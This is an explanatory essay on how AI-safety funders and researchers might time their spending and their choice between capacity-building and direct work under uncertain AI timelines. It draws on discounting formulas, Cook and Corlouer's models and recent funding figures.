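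Building a movement loses more value than self-improvement when the horizon shortens, because its growth compounds. Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% a year, compounded continuously, that would take about 23 years, while seven years would produce only about four hours. A movement that recruits too quickly may also change its values or fall apart, and people with a short deadline may be more tempted to take that risk.

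The remaining consideration is serial depth, the need to finish one stage of work before starting the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. A hundred researchers working for one year can't always replace ten working for ten. Long chains of research therefore have to start early, but Ord was least certain of this point, and the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years' lead. If a chain needs twelve years and the event is probably seven years away, the researcher should start at once, shorten the chain or give it up, unless, as Nesov argues, AI systems could finish it.

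Ord allowed for some early direct research where it would reveal which risks were credible or attract academics and donors. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's version argued further that a movement needs actual work to gather around, and that talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research. If so, some direct work also builds capacity, and a movement that postponed all of it might grow more slowly.

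In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. His reasons were that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later. This weakens the case for leaving direct work to the end, though it is compatible with Ord's preference for building capacity early. Ord's 2026 forecast has a median twelve years away, and the decade he set aside for that building is over.

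### How fast does capacity grow?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Non-technical staff grew roughly linearly over the same period, with some acceleration around 2023, so an incomplete count in 2022 probably explains part of their fivefold rise since then. The figures cover organisations known for AI safety and miss many academics who work on it elsewhere.

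A planner can't just use 21% as her g. The field grew partly because ChatGPT made AI famous and donors gave more money, so it would have grown somewhat even if its members had recruited nobody. But most of them were doing research, not recruiting, so a well-chosen effort to build the field might achieve more than 21%. Taken at face value, 21% a year is a continuous rate of 19%, which is well above the hazard for a seven-year median but below the 38% to 92% a year implied by Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast. Whether field-building beats direct work therefore depends heavily on which forecasters are right.

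Individual successes suggest much higher rates. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. According to *Broad timelines*, it had more than 10,000 members 17 years later, which means it grew by about 65% a year from its two founders. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to establish AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these cases because they worked, so anyone estimating how fast a new organisation will grow should also count those that closed after three years.

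More money and applicants may not be enough to sustain growth. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise beginners. Each senior person can guide only a few beginners before quality suffers, so organisations turn away promising candidates and hire people who need little help. Training more beginners therefore has diminishing returns. A programme that turns five experienced researchers into good mentors could add much more capacity than one that produces fifty more juniors.

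The usual training is short. Pivotal (2026) runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, followed by up to six months of further support for strong projects. Fellows typically produce a paper or a policy brief, but even if the whole eight months or so produced nothing, the fellowship would need to raise later productivity by only 7% to make up for it at a hazard of 10%, by 22% at 30% and by 50% at 61%. Qureshi's 2026 guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes a plan for moving into work on AI risk within months.

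Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee that someone can do useful work, though. Some people MATS interviewed said three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. About 80% of people who trained at MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is highly selective, so many of them might have done so without it.

The time spent looking for a job also counts. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models an engineer who leaves her job for up to six months to apply for posts in AI safety, and suggests a discount rate of roughly one divided by the number of years she expects before very capable AI. Suppose a new job would add as much each year, in pay and good done, as she gives up per year of searching. She then breaks even if her chance of success per year of searching equals the discount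 rate. Over the six months, that means a 5% chance of finding a job with a ten-year horizon, or 15% with a three-year horizon. Attempting a change that will probably fail can therefore be reasonable. But the new job does less extra good if an almost equally capable applicant would otherwise have taken it.

Her new skills may also lose their value before transformative AI arrives. MATS found that organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI will do more of it, and to put more weight on judgement about which research is worth doing. A student who spends two years learning to run experiments that others designed might then have between zero and three years to use the skill. If she expects a skill to lose 20% of its value each year, she should add about 22 percentage points to the hazard when she applies the growth rule. Learning to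 choose good research questions takes longer but may be safer.

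## How fast should a fixed budget be spent?

Money is the easiest kind of capacity to plan with, because a donor can save it, divide it between years in any amounts and guess roughly what it will earn. Suppose a donor has a fund of £1 million, adds nothing to it, and expects the event to make any unspent money useless. She has to choose what share of the fund to spend each year.

### The spending share

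Let the fund earn a return of r a year, and let the value of an extra pound fall as that year's spending rises, with curvature η as in the Ramsey rule. A pound she keeps grows at rate r, but the good it does later loses weight at rate δ + λ. If a pound would still do more good next year than this year, she should move some money to next year, which lowers the value of an extra pound then and raises it now. Her plan is the best possible when no such move helps, which requires her spending to grow each year at the rate

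(r − δ − λ) / η

If she always spends the same share s of the fund, the fund and her spending both grow at r − s. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = (δ + λ − (1 − η)r) / η

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a 2020 essay, gives this formula for a cause with only one funder and credits it to Ramsey and the economist Philip Trammell. The essay includes the hazard in the discount rate instead of writing it as a separate term. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* explains that Robert Merton derived a similar rule in 1969 for investors who also choose how much risk to take.

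When η is 1, the formula becomes s = δ + λ. With a hazard of 10% and no pure time preference, the donor should spend 10% of the fund a year, or about £100,000 in the first year, whatever the fund earns. The return doesn't matter here because its two effects cancel exactly. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes her richer over time, so she can afford to spend more now.

The table gives the best yearly share for other curvatures, with a return of 5% and δ at zero.

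| Hazard | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | save everything | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | save everything | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 55% | 30% | 17.5% |

In the two cells marked "save everything", the formula gives a negative share. Returns to spending diminish so slowly there that waiting another year always looks better, so no best plan exists. When the hazard equals the investment return, the donor should spend what the fund earns, whatever the curvature. The fund should grow if the hazard is lower than the return and shrink if it is higher.

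### The case for patience and its reversal

At low hazards, the formula supports patient philanthropy. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, donors with little time preference should usually invest most of their resources. Suppose the hazard is 0.1%, η is 1 and the return is 5%. A donor following the formula spends only £1,000 in the first year, while a neighbour with the same fund spends the whole return of £50,000 each year. The donor gives less than her neighbour every year for 80 years, but after a century she is giving about £134,000 a year.

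She has a 92% chance of reaching the year in which she overtakes her neighbour if the hazard is 0.1%, but only about one chance in 3,000 if it is 10%. So a new estimate of the hazard can completely change how fast a believer in patience thinks she should spend, even if her values stay the same.

In 2020, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gave a low estimate of the hazard from superintelligent AI, between 0.1% and 3% a year. It also included the risk that a donor loses her money or stops caring about her original aims. It put this risk at about 0.5% a year for a long-lived institution, but several small surveys suggested that around 10% of committed individual donors drop out each year. An individual who thinks she is typical therefore has a reason to spend quickly even if superintelligent AI is far away, unless she hands the money to an institution that will keep to her aims.

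The formula also assumes that a pound buys the same things each year. Patient donors to global health can study how the cost of saving a life has changed, but *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* says there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### When today's hazard is a poor guide

A donor who expects the hazard to change can't just put today's hazard into the formula. When η is 1, the best plan divides the fund's present value among the years in proportion to the weights S(t)e^(−δt). The sum of these weights is the value of an endless stream of benefits, measured in years of output. The share to spend now is therefore one divided by that sum, or 1/E[T] when δ is zero.

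For a constant hazard with a seven-year median, the share to spend now is 9.9%, as before. On Ord's dates, if the hazard stays at 1.8% after his 90% date, the expected horizon is about 36 years and the share is only 2.8%. The donor who gives equal credence to hazards of 1.7% and 61% estimates today's hazard at 31%, but her expected horizon is about 30 years, so she should spend 3.3% now.

That is surprisingly slow for someone who thinks AI may well arrive within two years. The slow hazard accounts for 29 of her 30 expected years, and the formula sets aside money for all of them. If she planned only for the next thirty years, she would spend 8%. She should probably not base how much she gives in 2027 on a vague belief about the 2080s. A pure time preference of 1% would have a smaller effect, raising the share from 3.3% to 5.2%.

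The formula treats the good done each year as separate, whereas money spent on AI safety mostly prepares people for the event. The formula still applies if each year's work adds permanently to preparedness and each extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of a good outcome by the same amount. Work done in year t then helps if the event comes after year t, which has probability S(t), so the donor faces the same problem as before. She needs a more complicated model if the work goes out of date, or if extra preparedness matters much more at some levels than at others.

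### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, goes well. The money can go towards research, which covers both training researchers and producing findings, or towards gaining influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Unspent money earns a return.

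With their central guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is money, R is research, I is influence, and a dash marks a yearly rate of change. The funder chooses x_R and x_I, the yearly spending on research and influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as methods change, while influence loses 25%, so half of it is gone after about 2.8 years. People who already have influence can gain more of it more easily. c(t) is the amount of influence a dollar buys, and it falls as companies and lobbyists compete for attention.

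| Input | Central guess in 2022 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Return on it | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | 5% to 40% at first, 3% to 15% later |
| Extra research growth from doubling research spending | 23% | 7% to 52% |
| Extra influence growth from doubling influence spending | 15% | 7% to 41% |
| Influence bought per dollar, with 2015 as 1 | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 eventually |
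| Yearly discount for other catastrophes | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |

Research and influence combine into preparedness, P, with each partly able to replace the other. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets the steepness of the curve. The funder then maximises

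∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the arrival density and d is the 2% discount. Q(t) takes the place of the emergency plan's quality.

The S shape means that preparedness has increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. In the medium case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10% chance of going well. One more unit of preparedness would have raised that chance by about 0.9 percentage points, but a unit adds 2.5 points once the chance has reached 50%. The funder needs 22 more units to get from 10% to 50%. In the easy case, she starts at 25% and needs about 5 or 6 units to reach 50%, while in the hard case she starts at 4% and needs 64.

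### Five to thirty-five per cent a year

The next table gives the approximate best yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figure in brackets is the gain in the discounted chance of success compared with spending 2% on research and 2% on influence every year.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
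| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% to 6.5% (2%) |

The gains are proportional, so a 15% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. In another run, Cook and Corlouer found that 50% more money raised the discounted chance by 22%, and 10% more money raised it by about 5%. By that measure, a 15% gain from better timing is about the same as the gain from having a third more money. Ten times as much money would roughly double the chance.

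The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 can let her money grow until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is likely by 2030, she has no time to save and has to try to reach it right away. The small gain in that case suggests that she usually fails.

These rates are at least twice those from the simple formula. With a curvature of 0.7 (equivalent to the exponent of 0.3 on research spending), a median of eight years, a 2% discount and a constant return, the formula gives about 7% if the money earns 20% a year and 12% if it earns 8.5%. Cook and Corlouer's funder has two extra reasons to hurry, because a concentrated effort achieves more on the S-shaped curve and influence is becoming more expensive. Cook and Corlouer attribute the later fall in influence spending to that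 rising price, so someone who thinks AI companies will remain as easy to influence as they are now should spend more slowly than the rates in the table.

The dates are also from 2022, when Metaculus's median for AGI was 2040. The table's shortest case had a median of eight years to AGI, which would mean about 2034 for a funder reading it at the end of 2026. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI development, which is far shorter than any timeline in the table.

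### A warning, and a check with uncertain inputs

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI is coming. A six-month warning in which she could spend 10% of her money raised the discounted chance of success by 36%. A year's warning in which she could spend 20% raised it by 56%. To their surprise, the possibility of a warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand. They speculate that the S-shaped curve causes this, because last-minute money has a similar effect to a larger starting fund.

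The size of these gains is unreliable because it depends on the unit of money. In the model, research grows with ordinary spending raised to the power 0.3, but with spending during the warning raised to the power 0.05. A fifth of a $4 billion fund, or $800 million, therefore buys 19% as much research during the warning as at other times if money is measured in millions of dollars, but only 0.6% as much if it is measured in single dollars. Even so, money that a funder can spend quickly is more useful if she expects a warning.

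In November 2022, Cook added a check that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges rather than using single guesses. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are well below the 12% for a medium difficulty and a 2040 median, partly because a fixed rate has to last for decades, and a funder who spent 35% a year would have little left if AGI came late. The check also let the return on money vary, sometimes enough for the fund to shrink. Cook used few random draws, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that rates above those of 2022 did better.

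### Spending capacity instead of money

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the choice between capacity and direct work. The planner has a stock of capacity, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. She can convert capacity into direct work, such as adding safety measures to current AI systems or asking a policymaker for a favour. Direct work loses value at a continuous rate of 50% a year, so only 37% of its value remains after two years.

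If the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, she should use no more than about 3% of her capacity a year at first. With a median of 2030, she should use 5% to 10%. Her rate of use peaks after the most likely arrival date, as the rule for perishable work implies. The early rates are low partly because Cook and Corlouer fitted a bell-like curve to the forecasts, which makes AGI in the next few years very unlikely. They accept that a higher probability for those years would raise the early rates.

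A funder could spend money quickly, as the first model implies, and still use capacity slowly, as the second implies, because paying to train researchers counts as spending in the first model and as building capacity in the second. For example, she could spend a quarter of her fund this year on training people and ask few of them to do urgent work. This won't work if she expects AGI within a year or two, because the people she trains wouldn't be ready in time.

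### What the models leave out

Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest omission is research that the funder doesn't pay for. If academics and AI companies would solve much of the problem anyway, the funder's money does less good, and she has more reason to wait and see what they miss. The model also holds diminishing returns constant, although a new field may have few projects to fund now and many later. Cook and Corlouer judged that funders in 2022 had too few staff to assess proposals and too few large projects to fund. The model assumes that a funder with a bigger budget can always find more projects worth funding, only of lower quality, so it doesn't allow for the harm she could do by spending so much that she damaged the field's reputation.

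Another problem is that the model's roughly forty inputs are guesses by Cook, who spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The program may also fail to find the best plan. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement, which funded much AI safety work, had $32.3 billion, and assumed that at least $4 billion would go to AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. The spending formula should include the risk of losing the money, which turned out to be more urgent, as well as the risk of AGI.

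Their comparison with actual spending is also rough. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a sixth of its $17.8 billion was for AI risk, which made its spending rate about 2.6%. A similar calculation for Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave 1.9%. Either rate would have been higher if a smaller share of that fortune had been meant for AI.

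Assuming a single funder is also a simplification. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) finds that funders with different time preferences react to one another's plans.

### How much is a better forecast worth?

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same models to estimate what a funder gains by changing her forecast. It compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with Metaculus's median at the time, 2039. A funder who moved from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed her spending to match, gained about 40%, while moving the other way gained about 20%. When success was hard, the largest gains went to a funder who had been wrongly confident in the early forecast, since she would otherwise have spent money that could have grown.

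But if her credence in the early forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, she gained little or nothing. The reason is that results near the best plan are nearly flat. The simple formula illustrates this. With η at 1, no pure time preference and a constant hazard, spending a share s when the best share is λ costs as much as losing a fraction of the fund equal to

1 − (s/λ) × e^(1 − s/λ)

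| Spending when the best rate is 10% | Equivalent loss of the starting fund |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 9% or 11% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 26% |

A donor who spends 11% when she should spend 10% loses very little, so a month spent deciding between those rates would probably be a waste. But an error of a factor of two or three is worth avoiding. Cook similarly concludes that better forecasts would help most if the funder is sure of short timelines and is already giving up capacity to act on that belief. In 2022, spending was too low even under the later forecast, so a funder with either forecast should have increased it.

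### Giving away a donor's own fund

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) takes up a smaller problem. Dickens had money in a donor-advised fund, an account whose contents must go to charity, and wanted to know how much to give each year. Dickens assumes that money stops mattering after the "singularity", when AI transforms the world. Dickens also assumes that a donor who knew the date should give equal amounts every year until then, because early gifts can have effects that build on themselves and later gifts benefit from better information.

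Suppose the event will come in either five years or ten, with even chances. Dickens divides the fund in half and spreads one half over five years and the other over ten. That means giving 15% of the original sum each year for five years, and then 5% a year if the event hasn't come. In general, the amount to give in year T is

∫ f(t)/t dt

with the integral running from T onwards. With a seven-year median, Dickens tried two curves for the date. One was log-normal, which makes half the median and twice the median equally likely limits. The other was a Pareto curve, with more weight on very late dates and no chance of the event in the first three years. Both gave about 20% of the original fund in the first year and less later. Dickens advises repeating the calculation every year.

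Splitting the money between the dates gives a slightly different schedule from the best single plan. With η at 1 and no investment return, the donor should give 13.3% a year for the first five years and 6.7% a year for the next five. She can give less at the start than under Dickens's split because money kept for the later years might not be wasted. Following Dickens's split would cost her the equivalent of only 1.7% of the fund, so the simpler method works well here. It works much less well for a constant hazard, where the formula gives an infinite amount at time zero because the event could come almost at once.

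Dickens's earlier model, from 2021, gave much lower spending rates. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everybody dies. If they have funded enough, they can use whatever money is left. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards.

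Much of the difference between Dickens's results and Cook and Corlouer's comes from the value of leftover money, which is worth nothing to Cook and Corlouer's funder. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the donors spent much faster, sometimes putting everything into one decade. So a funder needs a view on what money could buy after AGI. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses paying for AI labour while AI is improving very quickly, and ways to spend money after superintelligence exists. In the simple formula, if there is a one in three chance that the event leaves the fund exactly as useful as before, only two-thirds of the hazard counts, so a 10% hazard implies spending 6.7% a year.

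### Five per cent or fifty?

Dickens left investment returns out of the 2026 model, reasoning that a return of 5% a year above inflation would barely change the answer. A reader, OscarD, replied that funds betting on AI had done far better and that 50% to 100% a year might be reasonable. If AI, robotics and computer chips now make up 3% of the world's capital and will one day be nearly all of it, an investor in them could multiply her money about thirtyfold in a decade.

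That example supports a figure lower than 50%, since thirtyfold growth in ten years is about 41% a year. It also leaves out new investment from others, which would raise these industries' share of all capital without enriching existing owners. Dickens objected that other investors can also see the past returns, so prices should already reflect them. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful funds tend to fall back to average. An investor who expects 50% a year needs a reason to think the market still underestimates AI. OscarD accepted that others might reasonably trust the market's prices more.

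How much the dispute matters depends on the curvature η, which measures how quickly the donor's projects run into diminishing returns. With a hazard of 10% and η at 1, she should spend 10% a year whoever is right. With η at 2, she should spend about 7.5% if she expects a 5% return and about 25% if she expects a 50% return (about 41% compounded continuously). With η at 0.7, the value for research in Cook and Corlouer's model, she should spend about 12% if she expects 5% and save everything if she expects 50%. Optimism about AI shares can therefore justify either much faster or much slower giving, so the donor first has to decide which η fits her projects.

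### What large funders spend now

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has greatly increased its spending since 2022. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that Longview will direct about $350 million in 2026, based on the growth of a running total on Longview's website.

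These amounts are hard to convert into a share of the available money. A billion dollars a year is 5% of a $20 billion fund, 10% of a $10 billion fund and 35% of a $2.9 billion one. If Coefficient Giving still had the roughly $3 billion for AI that Cook and Corlouer assumed, its 2026 commitments would be about a third of that. But that figure is five years old, and Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures. In 2025 this came to more than $200 million across all causes. Commitments can also be paid out over several years. The safety research group Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

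Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster are close to those in the models. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, expects much more money from other donors later, and says that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives the last two reasons for faster giving to global health, so the expectation that AI will arrive soon explains only part of the increase.

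Expected gifts can justify spending a very high share of current money each year. Suppose a funder has $10 billion, faces a hazard of 10% a year and has a curvature of 1. She is certain to receive another $20 billion in two years if the event hasn't happened by then. At a return of 5% a year, that gift is worth about $18 billion today. She should spend 10% of the combined $28 billion each year, or $2.8 billion, which is 28% of what she has now.

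In practice, future money is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public. One of them, Anthropic, had done so by late November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher.

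A crash would probably also mean that AI was further away. Suppose a funder spends 30% of her fund a year because she thinks the hazard is 30%. If a crash removes 80% of the fund and lowers her estimate of the hazard to 5%, then under the formula she would spend 5% of the remaining fifth, or 1% of the original fund. Her grantees would lose nearly all their income in a year, just when they had more time to do useful work. She could reduce this risk by selling some AI shares now and paying several years of grants in advance, though paying in advance would leave her less to spend if AI came soon.

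## Should early arrival dates get more weight than their probability?

Besides choosing how fast to spend, a funder has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. The probability of each date is only part of that decision. She also needs to estimate her leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if the event comes at a particular date. The value of a plan is the sum, over all the possible dates, of

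probability of the date × the plan's leverage at that date

or ∫ f(T) L(T) dT if the event could come at any time. Hazard discounting is a special case, in which a benefit has full leverage if the event comes after it is due and none if the event comes before.

Leverage can vary more across arrival dates than probability does. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord sees no point in investing in a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important thing to do if there are ten years left. Someone who thought two years more likely than ten might still choose the European project.

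### Three dates and two plans

Suppose the researcher can spend her time testing current AI systems or setting up a training programme. The table shows how much useful work each plan would finish before the event, and how much good a unit of work would do at each date.

| Event comes in | Probability | Work done by testing | Work done by the training programme | Good per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
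| 2028 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 2035 | 50% | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 2045 | 30% | 10 | 14 | 0.5 |

If she ignores the last column, testing is worth 10 units and the programme 11.6, so she sets up the programme. If she includes it, testing is worth 6 + 5 + 1.5 = 12.5 units and the programme only 10.3. Nearly half of the value of testing comes from 2028, which has only a one in five chance. 2045 is more likely than 2028 but contributes just 12%.

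The same adjustment raises the standard for Ord's book. Without it, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as whatever he could do at once, because it has a one in five chance of coming too late. Suppose the quick option would do three times as much good if AI came within those five years as it would if AI came later. Its expected value would then be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8, or 1.4 times its value if AI came later. The book would still count in only 80% of cases, so it would have to be 1.4 / 0.8, or 1.75, times as good as the quick option would be if AI came later.

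Trevor Levin (2026), in a post subtitled *Why you might want to DIAL in to short timelines*, considers a similar choice about whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, she could do seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the rate with it, which gives the same total.

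Levin then replaces the arrival date with a spread of dates for the most important decisions about AI. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others after the arrival date, such as how to use what AI can do. The spread comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who in conversation endorsed putting 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. On these figures, the student gives up 15 points by studying and gains 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, which is 18, so the degree is slightly better.

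Finally, Levin triples the weight on the years before 2029 and cuts the weight on the years after 2036 to a third. After rescaling to 100, the student gives up 44 points and gains 17, so she should start work now. The multipliers are a weak point, because Levin adapted them from an internal Coefficient Giving survey that had asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be "totally wrong". But any multiplier above 1.2 on the early years would reverse the choice. Levin's assumption that the student does no good while she studies matters more, and Lawsen objected to the same assumption in the case of doctorates. If she did half as much good during the degree as in a job, she would give up only 22 points, and the degree would lose by 5.

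### The case for early dates

One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons in 2015 for preferring early work was that only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many more people will be able to prepare for a late one. He suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra hour is worth half as much if twice as many hours will go into the problem before the deadline.

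He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of an hour on the early case, relative to an hour on the late case, is the product of three ratios: how likely the early case is compared with the late one, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much more work the late case will receive in total. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. The medians gave

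0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

so an hour on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The estimates varied widely, however. One person thought the late case would receive only 1.4 times as much work, and with that figure an hour on the late case is worth about twice as much.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work. If somebody increases the total effort so far by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received, not on how large the field will become. An hour adds proportionally more to the case that has received less work. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one. An hour on the early case was therefore worth 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, times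 as much as an hour on the late case, which makes the late-case hour worth about 1.5 times as much. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

The number of technical AI safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, the total work done by 2038 would be 6.7 times the total done by 2028. Under the first model, an hour of ordinary research therefore does 6.7 times as much good if the event comes in 2028 as if it comes in 2038. But if the hour goes into recruiting people who recruit others, and their number also grows by 21% a year, its contribution grows as fast as the field and the advantage of the early date disappears. The argument from neglect is therefore much weaker for building a movement than for testing systems.

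Greenblatt made a broader case for early dates in a comment on Ord's *Broad timelines*. He agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He cited neglect, and also argued that work is easier to aim at an early arrival because less will have changed by then. People can guess which companies will build the AI, how they will train it and who will be in government. He also thought that people reason better about close, concrete problems than about distant ones.

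His view depends partly on his forecast. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Someone who shares his view of leverage but gives the early dates a 5% chance could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Greenblatt also expects an early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. Suppose a planner gives an early arrival a 20% chance, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 40% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The early case then adds 8 percentage points to the total risk and the late case adds 4, so two-thirds of the risk comes from the less likely case.

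But a danger can also be too great for extra work to make much difference. In Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped model, extra preparedness helps most when success and failure are about equally likely. A planner who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may therefore do more good by preparing for a later one, when success is achievable. Greenblatt's argument works best for people who think that either success or failure is a realistic possibility if AI comes soon.

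### The case for later dates

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor and MacAskill ask in which scenario effort would do the most good, leaving aside how likely each one is.

With more time, the people working on AI risk could raise more money and train more researchers. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years, although it could also lose members or abandon its aims. Science, philosophy and the design of institutions would also advance, partly with help from AI. People have publicly analysed several dangers in detail only in the last few years, such as a coup carried out with AI, so they may find better ways to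 prevent them.

AI would probably also improve more slowly once it began to do its own research. Software improvements can quickly feed back into further improvements, whereas designing chips and building factories takes longer. If software improvements alone are enough, the event is likely to be early and fast. Otherwise, institutions will have more warning, and may have a period in which AI systems about as capable as people work under human control. A funder could then use thousands of them without having to find and train each one.

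More time has drawbacks too. Governments and other donors would work more on the problem, which would make the world safer but leave less for any one person to add. China would be more likely to lead in AI, and the world would spend more years exposed to wars and engineered pandemics before it had advanced AI to help prevent them.

### What the future is worth if AI doesn't take over

The most original part of the note concerns what people gain by preventing a takeover. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. The value of such work is therefore

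reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second factor for the three dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in something close to the best possible future, and that humanity will very probably miss it if any of several things goes wrong in the next century. The table gives their probabilities that each of these things goes right, assuming AI doesn't take over and everything in the rows above has gone right.

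| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
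| All four | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

A fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone right. They set it at 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it would vary.

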